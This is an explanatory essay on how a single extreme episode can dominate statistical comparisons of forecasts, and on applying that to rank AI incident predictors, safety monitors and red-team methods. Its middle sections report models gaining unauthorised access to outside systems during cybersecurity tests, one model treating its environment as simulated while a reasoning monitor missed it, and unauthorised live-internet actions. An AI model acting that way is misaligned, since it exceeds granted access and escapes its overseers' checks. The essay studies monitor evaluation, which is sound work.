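# When a single episode drives evidence about AI safety methods or risk predictors

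## Why one episode can decide a comparison of forecasts or safety methods

Forecast comparison is the branch of statistics used to decide which of two methods predicts better, and whether the gap between them is more than luck. Economists developed much of it for series such as output growth and inflation. The usual approach averages each method's errors over a record of past cases and compares the two averages. This works well unless one short event, such as a financial crisis or a pandemic, produces errors many times larger than those in the rest of the record. The averages then mostly reflect that event. People who choose between AI safety methods face the same problem, because serious failures of AI systems are rare and a method's good record may depend on one of them.

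Take two predictors, A and B, which forecast how many AI incidents a company will record each month. The numbers are invented.

| Month | Incidents | Forecast of A | Forecast of B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss differential (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 | 11 | 144 | 49 | 95 |
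| 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 6.5 | | | 18.6 | 7.0 | 11.6 |

In seven of the eight months, predictors A and B are about equally good. In month five, both miss badly, and A misses by more. Does this record show that B is better?

### Loss, loss differential and the two ways a test can fail

A loss is a number that measures how bad a forecast error or a missed incident was. The table uses squared error, as does *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021), a survey of how economists evaluate forecasts when conditions change. The loss differential is method A's loss minus method B's loss on the same case or in the same period, so a positive number means that B did better.

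Over all eight months, B's average loss is 7.0 and A's is 18.6. Without month five, A does better, averaging 0.7 to B's 1.0. Month five accounts for 97% of A's total loss because squaring makes a large error count for far more than several small ones. With the absolute error (the distance between forecast and outcome), that share falls to 71%. The two predictors then tie over the seven ordinary months, so B's whole lead comes from month five.

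A statistical test of such a gap starts from the hypothesis of equal predictive ability, that the loss differential is zero on average. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, require this to hold at each point of the record, so a real difference in a single month contradicts the hypothesis. However, a test may not detect such a brief difference. The standard test, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the average loss differential by its estimated standard error.

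How far a test can be trusted depends on its false-positive rate and its power. The false-positive rate is how often the test finds a difference when there is none. Analysts commonly aim for 5%, so among 1,000 pairs of equally good predictors, the test would wrongly find a difference in about 50. Power is how often the test finds a difference that exists. A test with 20% power, applied to 1,000 pairs that truly differ, would find the difference in about 200 and miss it in the other 800. A result of "no significant difference" from such a test is very weak evidence that two methods are equal.

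An episode can hide a difference as well as create one. Iacone and colleagues compared a survey of professional forecasters with a naive benchmark for US economic growth. Standard tests favoured the survey on data that excluded the COVID-19 period but not on data that included it, although the disturbance mostly affected two or three quarters.

### Scoring predictors, monitors and red-team methods

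An incident predictor is a model, score or forecaster that predicts how many incidents will occur, where they will occur, or how severe they will be. Numerical predictions can be scored with squared or absolute error as the loss. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that squared error suits a forecast of the mean and absolute error a forecast of the median. When a few incidents are much worse than the rest, the mean and the median can be far apart, so whoever makes the prediction should know in advance which one to supply.

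If the predictor outputs a probability, two common losses are the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose one predictor gave an incident a 1 in 100 chance, another gave it 1 in 10,000, and the incident occurs. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A single event can add at most 1 to a predictor's total Brier score, but it can add any amount to the total logarithmic score, enough to outweigh years of good forecasts.

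A monitor is a system that watches an AI model's actions or outputs and flags suspected misbehaviour. It outputs either a flag or a suspicion score that becomes a flag above some threshold. A natural loss function adds the severity of each missed incident and a smaller penalty for each flag on harmless activity. Without the second penalty, a monitor could achieve zero loss by flagging everything.

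A real case shows how the penalties for misses and flags can affect the ranking of monitors. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It checked whether various monitors would have caught them. A classifier built to stop dangerous actions by coding agents would have blocked two of the three incidents on which Anthropic tried it, but mostly failed on the one involving an internal research model. Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, caught that incident but missed the one involving the model Claude Mythos 5, whose reasoning described its surroundings as simulated. If every miss counts as 1, each of these monitors has a loss of 1 on the three incidents. If misses are weighted by severity, the coding-agent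 classifier ranks higher, because Anthropic considered the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. A set of classifiers that look for hacking would have caught all three incidents, but they also flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in every transcript, so their rank depends on the penalty for each flag. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

A red-team method searches for inputs on which a model fails. It outputs a set of attacks, and a person or another model judges whether each one succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual summary, the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks judged successful. One minus that rate is a simple loss for the method, but it counts a trivial failure the same as a dangerous one because the judge answers only yes or no. An alternative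 is to list failures already known to exist and define the loss as the total severity of those the method misses.

Whichever loss is used, both methods must be scored on the same cases under the same rule. Chouldechova and colleagues liken some published comparisons of attacks to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A similar mismatch occurs when one attack gets many attempts at each prompt, with only the best counted, and the other gets a single attempt.

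Treating monitors and red-team methods in this way extends the economists' framework, which deals with forecasts of a variable over time. Losses are easy to calculate in the same way, but the tests may not apply, because several of them rely on the order of the observations in time and a batch of red-team prompts has no such order.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Once everyone accepts the loss function, we can check "B did better in this record" by arithmetic from the table. "B is better on average" is a claim about the process that generated the eight months, and "B will be better in the next severe event" is a prediction about a small and unusual part of that process. A single bad month can make the first claim true without settling the other two.

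Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, which concern the outcomes observed, from inferential claims, which generalise from them. In their invented example, one attack succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. That difference describes the observed results, but calling the first attack superior requires evidence about attacks nobody has run yet. It also requires an evaluative judgement that the score measures something that matters. For example, defining unsafe output as any text containing the word "hibiscus" would be precise but useless.

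"Better on average" can mean more than one thing. Rossi distinguishes the accuracy a model would have if its builders knew its true parameters from the accuracy it achieves with parameters estimated from limited data. The first matters to a researcher who wants to know which theory is right, but someone choosing a monitor for next month needs the second, because they will be using the monitor with its estimated parameters.

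Safety decisions often depend on the claim about the next severe event, but testing that claim only on past severe events favors forecasters who always predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues showed this by simulating 10,000 outcomes. They compared a forecaster who knew everything knowable about each outcome with an "extremist" who took the same forecast and always added 2.5. Over all the outcomes, the informed forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among roughly the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect a review only after a disaster have reason to exaggerate, since nobody checks them if the disaster does not come.

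Predictor B is probably not an extremist of this kind. It forecast 11 incidents in month five and never more than 7 in any other month, which suggests that it reacted to something. We can't tell from one month whether it reacted to a reliable warning sign or a coincidence. Success in one upheaval also doesn't guarantee success in the next phase. Rossi recounts that the US Federal Reserve and a panel of professional forecasters were both roughly on target for output growth between 2003 and 2007. Both then underestimated the recession, the panel by more, and overestimated the recovery, the Federal Reserve by more.

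### Why AI incidents are prone to this problem

Serious incidents are rare, even in very large records. After the cases described above became known, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million for closer review, but the search found no incidents as severe as the four already known. A comparison of monitors on those transcripts would therefore include only four incidents of that severity.

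Incidents also differ greatly in severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, studied 1,498 incidents from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5, the highest rating. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) classed 96% of autonomous-vehicle incidents as negligible or minor. Giudici and colleagues stress that such ratings rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Anyone who converts the ratings into losses has to decide how many incidents rated 1 are as bad as one rated 5, and that decision can determine in advance how much weight the ten worst cases get.

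Incidents also often share a cause. All four of Anthropic's occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and each time a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet although it had been told it was not. Four such incidents carry less information than four unrelated ones, because a monitor that happens to suit the shared circumstances will tend to do well on all of them.

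Developers also replace their models quickly. The four incidents involved four different Claude models, and newer ones behave differently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are probably too high, since an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic is wary of fine rankings from this set-up. Still, a gap that large suggests that losses recorded on one model may be a poor guide to losses on its successor. Waiting for more data is therefore less useful to a safety team than to an economist studying a single economy, because new incidents will often come from a different model.

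People have little experience forecasting AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as at an early stage, while aviation, epidemiology and cybersecurity already forecast incidents routinely.

### What counts as one episode

An episode is one event, or a short run of events with a common cause, that is brief compared with the whole record. For example, nine months of a pandemic are an episode in thirty years of economic data, but not in one year of data, because they make up most of it.

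Deciding which events belong together is harder. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs, because in one of them four runs of the same evaluation attacked the same target. They can be counted as seven runs, four incidents, or one episode with a single underlying cause. The choice affects how easily a monitor could catch everything by luck. A monitor with a one-half chance of catching any given event would catch all seven runs only once in 128 tries if the runs are independent, but half the time if it always catches either all of them or none.

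Which incidents belong to the episode also depends on what is taken as their common cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so this incident falls outside the episode if the common cause is the misconfiguration. It belongs to the episode if the common cause is a tendency of the model to act recklessly in pursuit of a task, but then some of the other incidents, which involved other models, may not.

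Incident databases have rules for such cases, but the rules leave room for judgement. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to attach later reports of the same event to the existing record. A separate event with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm is a "variant", though editors may give it a full record if merging would obscure something important. A coordinated campaign can have one record while a single event within it has another. These rules are meant to help people find and understand incidents, but an analyst who counts the entries also adopts them as a statistical assumption. Sidhu and colleagues include among their open problems how to decide when an incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. These choices can change which method performs better, so an analyst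 should make them before looking at the losses.

How much one episode can matter depends on how the losses are distributed. The tallest of a thousand adults adds very little to their total height, but a billionaire in a group of a thousand people may own more than all the others combined. Wealth has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate sums and averages. The tail index describes how fast the extremes become rarer. If monthly losses are distributed like heights, month five was a rare exception, and a few more years of data will dilute it. If they are distributed like wealth, months of that kind account for most of the loss to be prevented, and a longer record may include a worse one. Eight months of data are far too few to tell which distribution applies.

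## What one extreme event does to a test of average accuracy

An analyst could apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the eight-month record of predictors A and B, in which B's average loss is lower by 11.6. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) presents the test, which works with almost any loss function. The forecast errors need not be normally distributed or average zero, and they may be correlated over time and between the two forecasters.

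### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

The test computes one number:

t = √T × d̄ / σ̂

Here T is the number of periods, d̄ is the average loss differential, and σ̂ measures how much the differentials vary. The standard error of the average is σ̂/√T, so t is the average differential measured in standard errors. If the two methods are equally good and the record is long, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. An analyst who accepts a 5% false-positive rate therefore reports a difference whenever t lies outside that range.

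The square of σ̂ estimates the long-run variance, which is T times the variance of the average loss differential. If the differentials in different periods are unrelated, this equals their ordinary variance. Often they are related, because a forecaster who misreads a downturn in one month tends to misread it in the next, and the standard error should then be larger. A common estimate adds up the covariances between periods:

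σ̂² = c₀ + 2 × [sum over l = 1, …, M of ((M − l)/M) × c_l]

Here c₀ is the ordinary variance of the differentials, and c_l is the covariance between differentials l periods apart. The analyst chooses the bandwidth M, which sets how far apart two periods can be and still be included. More distant pairs get less weight.

Suppose the differentials in a 40-month record are all zero except in four consecutive months, when a single cause made each one 10. With the ordinary variance, t is 2.1, and the analyst reports a difference. With the long-run variance and M = 3, t falls to 1.4, because the correction goes part of the way towards counting the four months as one event.

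The test works only if the correlation over time in the accuracy gap between the two forecasts fades quickly. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that power falls as this correlation becomes more persistent, and that beyond a certain point the test finds differences that do not exist. Naive benchmarks are especially likely to make the correlation persistent, since a crude forecast can miss in the same direction for years. It can therefore be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor one than that it beats one nearly as good. When Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple statistical model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the test found no significant difference, although the constant forecast was less accurate at short horizons.

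Short records also require a threshold above 1.96 because σ̂ is imprecise. With 80 periods and a bandwidth of 8, Iacone and colleagues use 2.26.

### Why one large value gives a statistic of 1

Take a record of T periods in which every loss differential is zero except one, which equals c. The average is c/T. The squared deviations from that average add up to c²(T − 1)/T, and dividing by T − 1 gives a variance of c²/T. The standard error is the square root of this variance divided by √T, which comes to |c|/T. Therefore

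t = (c/T) / (|c|/T) = 1 if c is positive, and −1 if c is negative.

The size of c doesn't affect t, because a larger c raises the average and the standard error in the same proportion. A differential of 10 gives the same t as a differential of 10 million. This calculation uses the ordinary variance, but the long-run variance gives almost the same answer (1.04 for 40 periods with M = 3 and the large value away from the ends of the record). A t of 1 is weak evidence, since a standard normal variable is at least that far from zero about 32% of the time.

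The eight-month record comes close to this case. The squared differentials sum to 9,039, of which month five contributes 9,025, and t is 0.98 with the ordinary variance. If A had forecast 118 incidents for that month instead of 6, its loss would have been 10,000 instead of 144, but t would have risen only to 1.00.

The algebra does not involve time, so it also applies to a batch of red-team prompts, although the economists did not have that use in mind. If two red-team methods score the same on 39 prompts, and on the fortieth one finds a catastrophic failure that the other misses, the t-statistic for the difference in their average scores is 1, however severe the failure.

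### How a consistent lead disappears

If the loss differential has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 over 39 periods, with no correlation between periods, the standard error is 1/√39, or 0.16, and t is 6.2, which is very strong evidence that B is better. If B then does better by 101 in one more period, the average rises to 3.5, but the standard error rises to 2.5 and t falls to 1.4.

The table shows the same record with different values in the last period.

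| Loss differential in period 40 | Average | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 6.4 |
| 11 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 4.2 |
| 41 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| 101 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 1.4 |
| 1,001 | 26.00 | 25.00 | 1.0 |

B's measured lead grows from row to row while t shrinks, because the test summarises all 40 periods with a single standard deviation, which doesn't show that 39 of them hardly varied. With a value of 101 in the last period, the standard deviation is 15.8, and an average of 3.5 over 40 periods is unremarkable for a process that varies so much.

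If the last period goes against B by a similar margin, with a differential of −99, the average becomes −1.5 and t is −0.6. That one period reverses the apparent order of the two methods, but the difference between them is not statistically significant.

### The theorem on a single large shock

Iacone and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They write the loss differential in period s as

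d_s = δ₁/√T + δ₂T^a × I_s + u_s

The first term is a small advantage that one method has in every period. In the second, I_s equals 1 in the period of the episode and 0 in all others, so δ₂T^a is the size of the shock, and the exponent a determines how fast the shock grows as the record gets longer. The last term, u_s, is noise that averages zero. Real shocks do not grow with the length of the record, but letting this one grow is a mathematical device for describing its size relative to √T. The advantage is the same in every period but is set smaller for longer records, because the test would otherwise detect it with certainty on a long enough record, leaving no variation in power to study.

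As T increases, t approaches one of three limits, where Z is a standard normal variable and σ² is the long-run variance of the noise.

| Growth of the shock | Limit of t |
|---|---|
| Slower than √T (a < 1/2) | Z + δ₁/σ |
| As fast as √T (a = 1/2) | (σZ + δ₁ + δ₂) / √(σ² + δ₂²) |
| Faster than √T (a > 1/2) | 1 or −1 |

A shock that grows more slowly than √T does not change the test's result. If the shock grows faster than √T, t settles at 1 or −1, depending on which method the shock favoured, so it never reaches 1.96, even when one method has a steady advantage in the other periods.

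For a record of fixed length, the formula for a = 1/2 is the useful one. In the 40-period example, a constant advantage of 1 gives δ₁ = √40, or 6.3. The last period exceeds the others by 100, so δ₂ = 100/√40, or 15.8. With σ = 1, the formula gives a t-statistic centred on 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so it has practically no chance of exceeding 1.96.

The formula also covers a difference that exists only in the episode. If δ₁ is zero and δ₂ is twice σ (with 40 periods, a shock of about 12.6 times the standard deviation of the noise), the test finds a difference less than 1% of the time. It would find one 5% of the time if the methods were equally good, so in this case a real difference makes a positive result less likely.

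In the proof, the shock affects both the numerator and the denominator of t. It adds δ₂T^a/T to the average, which becomes δ₂T^(a − 1/2) in the numerator after multiplying by √T. It adds approximately the square of that, δ₂²T^(2a − 1), to the estimated variance. The covariances between periods add very little, because a one-period shock never overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by one or more periods. The products of shock and noise also become negligible relative to the other terms.

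The terms that remain depend on a. If a is below 1/2, both contributions of the shock shrink to zero and the usual result holds. If a is above 1/2, they dominate every other term, and t becomes δ₂ divided by its own absolute value. If a is exactly 1/2, they stay comparable in size to the noise, so none of these terms drops out. A standard inequality eliminates the shock–noise products in the other two cases, but in this one Iacone and colleagues have to show separately that the products average zero and that their variance vanishes.

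The theorem assumes that the noise has at least four finite moments and that its correlation fades over time. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary losses with a very heavy tail, which can also distort the test's false-positive rate.

The comparison with √T shows that shorter records are more vulnerable, because √T is 6.3 for 40 periods and 100 for 10,000. Iacone and colleagues therefore consider the danger greater for quarterly economic data than for long financial series. Records of serious AI incidents are closer in length to the quarterly data. The argument also holds for an episode that lasts several periods, if those periods are few compared with the whole record. Iacone and colleagues suggest that including the recession after the 2008 financial crisis may also reduce the test's power, though by less than including the pandemic does, because the shock was smaller.

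### The fluctuation test and its window

One possible remedy is to look at parts of the record separately. Rossi and her fellow economist Raffaella Giacomini introduced the fluctuation test in 2010 for methods whose relative accuracy changes over time. It moves a window of k periods along the record and computes for each position

F = (sum of the loss differentials in the window) / (σ̂√k)

The test statistic is the largest absolute value of F. Since the largest of many values is often high by chance, the threshold must exceed 1.96. At a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold is 3.39 if the window covers 10% of the record and 3.01 if it covers 30%.

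Rossi illustrates the test with the pound-dollar exchange rate. Using monthly data from 1973, she compared forecasts from an interest-rate model with those from a "random walk", which predicts no change. The mean squared errors were almost identical, at 0.0249 and 0.0245, and standard tests found no significant difference. The fluctuation test showed that the interest-rate model did better in the mid-1980s, but not afterwards.

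That advantage lasted long enough to fill a window. A much briefer episode causes the same problem as before, because the test estimates σ̂ from the whole record, including the shock. Suppose again that all the differentials are zero except one, equal to c. Any window that contains it has a sum of c, and σ̂ is approximately |c|/√T. As in the Diebold–Mariano test, c cancels, so the largest absolute value of F is about √(T/k) whatever the size of the shock. This is 3.16 with a window of 10%, just below the threshold of 3.39, and 1.83 with a window of 30%, far below the threshold of 3.01.

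An episode that fills more of the window is more likely to push the statistic past its threshold. Suppose a series of 80 periods has three consecutive large differentials of equal size and zeros elsewhere, and σ̂ is estimated with M = 3. A window of eight periods gives a statistic of 3.9, which passes its threshold, while a window of 24 gives 2.2, which does not. The theory behind the thresholds requires a window with many observations, which limits how far the window can be shortened. According to Iacone and colleagues, the simulations that Giacomini and Rossi published with the test showed distorted false-positive rates for very short windows.

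Rossi recommends the one-time reversal test for large and sudden changes. It tries each possible date and checks whether relative accuracy differs before and after it. The test suits a lasting change, such as one model overtaking another, better than a temporary one.

### Accuracy that varies over longer periods

Suppose method B is better in the first half of a record and method A is better by the same amount in the second half. This violates the hypothesis that the expected loss differential is zero in every period. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, test a weaker hypothesis that A and B can still satisfy, which is that the expected differentials average zero over the record.

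They prove that the Diebold–Mariano test is far too cautious in this situation. As the record gets longer, its false-positive rate falls to zero instead of staying at 5%, and its power to detect small average differences also falls. The cause is again the estimated variance. The test measures each differential's deviation from the average of the whole record, so it counts a slow shift in relative accuracy as noise. Neighbouring periods deviate in the same direction, which adds positive covariances, and the variance estimate grows without limit as the bandwidth increases.

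Harvey and colleagues instead subtract a local average, calculated mainly from nearby periods. In one simulation with 150 periods, the expected differential moved from −0.5 to 0.5 while the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The two methods were equally good on average, so the test should have reported a difference 5% of the time. The standard version did so 0.1% of the time and the modified version 4.9%.

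The correction can change a test's conclusion. Harvey and colleagues compared two forecasts of British house prices over 132 quarters, one using rents and the other using only past house prices. For forecasts one quarter ahead, scored by absolute error, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.21. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the forecasts are equally good. The modified test gave 0.036, in favour of the forecast from past prices. With squared error, neither test showed a significant difference.

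This work does not settle how to handle one extreme event. The theory allows sudden breaks in the expected differential but requires the differential's expected value to stay within fixed limits, which excludes a shock whose size grows with the length of the record. In a second application, to US economic growth, Harvey and colleagues ended their data in 2019 because they considered growth forecasts unreliable during the pandemic.

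Relative accuracy may also depend on conditions that come and go. *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence* (Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2021) lets the expected difference in loss between two methods take one value when an observed variable, such as economic growth, is below a threshold and another when it is above. The threshold doesn't have to be known beforehand, because the test tries a range of candidates and combines the results, using simulated critical values that account for the search. A significant result can mean either that one method is better throughout or that the ranking depends on the state.

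In simulations where each method was better half the time, so that their advantages cancelled out, the test by Odendahl and colleagues detected the difference more often as the difference grew. The Diebold–Mariano and fluctuation tests detected it only about 5% of the time, however large it was, although the fluctuation test might do better if each state lasted longer. Odendahl and colleagues also applied their test to forecasts of the extra return on US shares over safe assets. It found that a forecast based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates beat the historical average when economic growth was low, but the other two tests did not detect this.

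Such a finding is more useful than knowing that B was once better for a while, since it shows when to use each method. A safety team might extend the test to ask whether one monitor is better when an AI agent has internet access and another when it does not, but both conditions would have to occur often. Odendahl and colleagues only consider thresholds between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the state variable, so each state must cover at least 15% of the record, or six periods out of 40. An event that happened once is not a state in this sense. Short records are a problem here too, since with 50 forecasts the versions of the test with a sharp threshold had false-positive rates of 10% to 14% instead of the intended 5%.

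### What a non-significant result means

The Diebold–Mariano test shows no significant difference in either the 40-period record or the eight-month record of predictors A and B, but the two records differ once the extreme period is removed. In the 40-period record, removing the last period raises t from 1.4 to 6.2, so B has a steady lead over the other 39 periods. Removing month five from the eight-month record changes t from 0.98 to −0.5, so B has no such lead in the remaining months.

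The test's failure to find a significant difference does not justify buying the cheaper of the two monitors. In the 40-period record, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average loss differential runs from −1.4 to 8.4. It includes zero, but it also includes differences several times larger than B's steady lead of 1. A safety team could treat the monitors as equivalent only if every value in the interval were too small to matter. Even this interval is doubtful, because it relies on a normal approximation that works poorly when one period dominates the average.

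Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving short periods of extreme instability out of the comparison. Doing this with the 40 periods recovers the evidence of B's steady lead, but it also narrows the question to ordinary periods. If a company runs a monitor mainly to catch rare and severe incidents, the excluded period may be the one it cares about most.

If events like the one in period 40 happen from time to time, the original t of 1.4 is a reasonable answer to the question of whether B is better on average, extreme events included. Such events would largely determine which method has the lower average loss in the long run, and the next one could favour A. The record contains only one, which is not enough to estimate how often they happen or which method usually does better when they do.

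## When the largest losses are rare or have not yet happened

Suppose a safety team is considering replacing monitor A with monitor B. Each month, B has a 99% chance of saving the team one unit of reviewing time and a 1% chance of missing an incident that A would have caught, which would leave the team 99 units worse off. The loss differential (A − B) is 1 with probability 0.99 and −99 with probability 0.01. Its average is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, so the two monitors have the same expected loss.

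The team has five years of monthly data. If the months are independent, the chance that the record contains no missed incident is 0.99 to the power 60, or about 55%. Without a missed incident, B wins every month by exactly 1. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is infinite (or very large, if there is a little random noise), and the analyst reports that B is better.

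| Incidents B missed in 60 months | Probability | Average differential | Estimated standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7% | 1.00 | 0 | infinite |
| 1 | 33.2% | −0.67 | 1.67 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 9.9% | −2.33 | 2.34 | −1.0 |
| 3 or more | 2.2% | −4.00 or lower | 2.84 or higher | −1.4 or lower |

The test's false-positive rate is therefore about 55% instead of 5%, and nearly all the false positives favour B. The true standard error of a 60-month average is 1.28. An analyst who knew this would get a t of only 0.78 from a record with no missed incidents, but no one could estimate the true standard error from such a record alone.

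A worse monitor can look better for the same reason. If B missed an incident in 2% of months, it would be worse than A by 1 unit a month on average, but 30% of 60-month records would contain no miss and would show B as significantly better.

Collecting more data helps only slowly. When a record of n months contains exactly one miss, t equals (n − 100)/100, so one miss in 300 months (25 years) still gives a t of 2.0 in B's favour. The false-positive rate at that length is about 20%.

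### Why a limit on the worst loss matters

The problem gets worse as the large loss gets rarer. If B loses 9,999 units with probability 1 in 10,000, the monitors are still equally good on average, but over 99% of 60-month records and 90% of 1,000-month records are perfect. However long the record is, a loss can be rare enough that it probably won't appear. *On Non-parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems* (Romano, 2004) notes that the ordinary t-test therefore has a worst-case false-positive rate of 100% at every sample size for most broad families of distributions.

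A better statistical test cannot solve this problem. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that if a test keeps its false-positive rate at 5% for every distribution with a finite mean, its power is at most 5%, however large the true difference (restated in Zhu and Duchi, 2026, *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*). An analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting a difference at random 5% of the time.

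This is because a process in which B is better can be altered by adding a tiny probability of a loss so large that the average differential becomes zero. Samples from the original and altered processes will almost always look the same, so a test that rarely reports a difference for the altered process must also rarely report one for the original. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) notes that the theorem holds even if the variance and all higher moments are finite, so ruling out infinite variance is not enough.

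A known limit on the worst loss does help. Zhu and Duchi prove that when observations cannot fall below a known value, a particular likelihood ratio gives a valid p-value for a sample of any size. Their work is not about monitors, but the formula can easily be applied to the example. If B can never do worse than A by more than 99 units in a month, a perfect record of n months has a p-value of 0.99 to the power n. The p-value is 0.55 after 60 perfect months, which is no evidence, and it takes 299 perfect months to fall below 0.05.

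Some losses, such as the Brier score, have a built-in limit, but the damage from an AI incident has no obvious maximum. A team could cap each loss at a chosen value, but its conclusion would then be about capped losses and would not show which monitor is better at preventing damage above the cap.

### The tail index

The monitor example has only one size of large loss. Real losses usually come in many sizes, with larger ones rarer, and the tail index κ measures how quickly they become rarer. For large x,

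probability that a loss exceeds x ≈ C / x^κ

where C is a constant. Doubling x makes such losses 8 times rarer if κ is 3, but only 2.8 times rarer if κ is 1.5, so a lower index means a heavier tail. The average of the p-th power of the loss is finite if p is below κ and infinite if p is above it. The variance depends on the second power and is therefore infinite if κ is below 2, while the mean is not finite if κ is below 1.

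Any actual record has a finite variance. If the underlying distribution has infinite variance, though, the variance calculated from the record does not converge as the record gets longer, because longer records tend to contain larger extremes. The largest of n values is typically of the order of n^(1/κ), which grows faster than √n when κ is below 2. The theorem on a single large shock assumed such growth as a mathematical device, but it occurs in ordinary data when the tails are this heavy.

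If κ is between 1 and 2, the average still converges to the true mean, but slowly. Its typical error is proportional to n^(1/κ − 1). Halving the error takes 4 times as much data when the variance is finite, 8 times as much when κ is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as much when κ is 1.1.

Using squared error as the loss halves the tail index κ, because a squared error exceeds x when the size of the error exceeds √x, which has a probability of about C / x^(κ/2). For example, forecast errors with an index of 3 have a finite variance, but their squares have an index of 1.5 and an infinite variance. Using absolute error leaves the index unchanged.

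This halving applies to each method's own loss, and the loss differential can have a lighter tail. If the outcome is y and the forecasts are f_A and f_B, the difference between the squared errors is

(y − f_A)² − (y − f_B)² = (f_B − f_A)(2y − f_A − f_B)

As long as both forecasts stay within a limited range, only y can be extreme, and it isn't squared on the right-hand side. In month five of the eight-month record, for example, 36 incidents instead of 18 would have raised predictor A's loss from 144 to 900, but the loss differential only from 95 to 275. If the forecasts can also be wildly wrong, the differential may no longer grow more slowly than the loss.

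Loss differentials with infinite variance seem to occur in finance. Yamashita (2021), in *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, estimated the tail index for comparisons of volatility forecasts and found mostly values below 2.

### False positives when the variance is infinite

Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, worked out what happens to the test in this case. They study the statistic

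T = (sum of the loss differentials) / √(sum of their squares)

which is close to the Diebold–Mariano statistic without the correction for correlation over time. With finite variance, no single period matters much in a long record, and T approaches a normal distribution. With an index between 1 and 2, a handful of the largest differentials dominate both the sum and the sum of squares, however long the record. T then approaches the ratio of two random variables that depend on each other, and this ratio does not have a normal distribution. The proof allows extreme values to come in clusters, provided that long clusters become increasingly rare.

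The ratio is not centred on zero if the extremes favour one method more often than the other. Suppose 90% of the extreme differentials are positive, which means they are disasters for method A, and the differentials are uncorrelated over time. If the two methods are equally good, the limit of T under Frederiksen and colleagues' formula averages −0.6 at an index of 1.5 and −4.7 at an index of 1.1. A negative T favours A. Because good results the rest of the time balance A's rare disasters, in most records A looks better than it is, like monitor B in the example above.

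Frederiksen and colleagues simulated 10,000 records for each of several indices and record lengths to check how much this matters. In every simulation, the two methods were equally good on average, and half of each period's differential carried over into the next. When extremes in both directions were equally common, the Diebold–Mariano test worked fairly well, with false-positive rates between 3% and 8%. The next table shows the rates when 90% of the extreme shocks went in one direction, both for this test and for subsampling, an alternative way of setting the thresholds.

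| Tail index | Diebold–Mariano, 1,000 periods | Diebold–Mariano, 100,000 periods | Subsampling, 1,000 periods | Subsampling, 100,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 1.7 | 11% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

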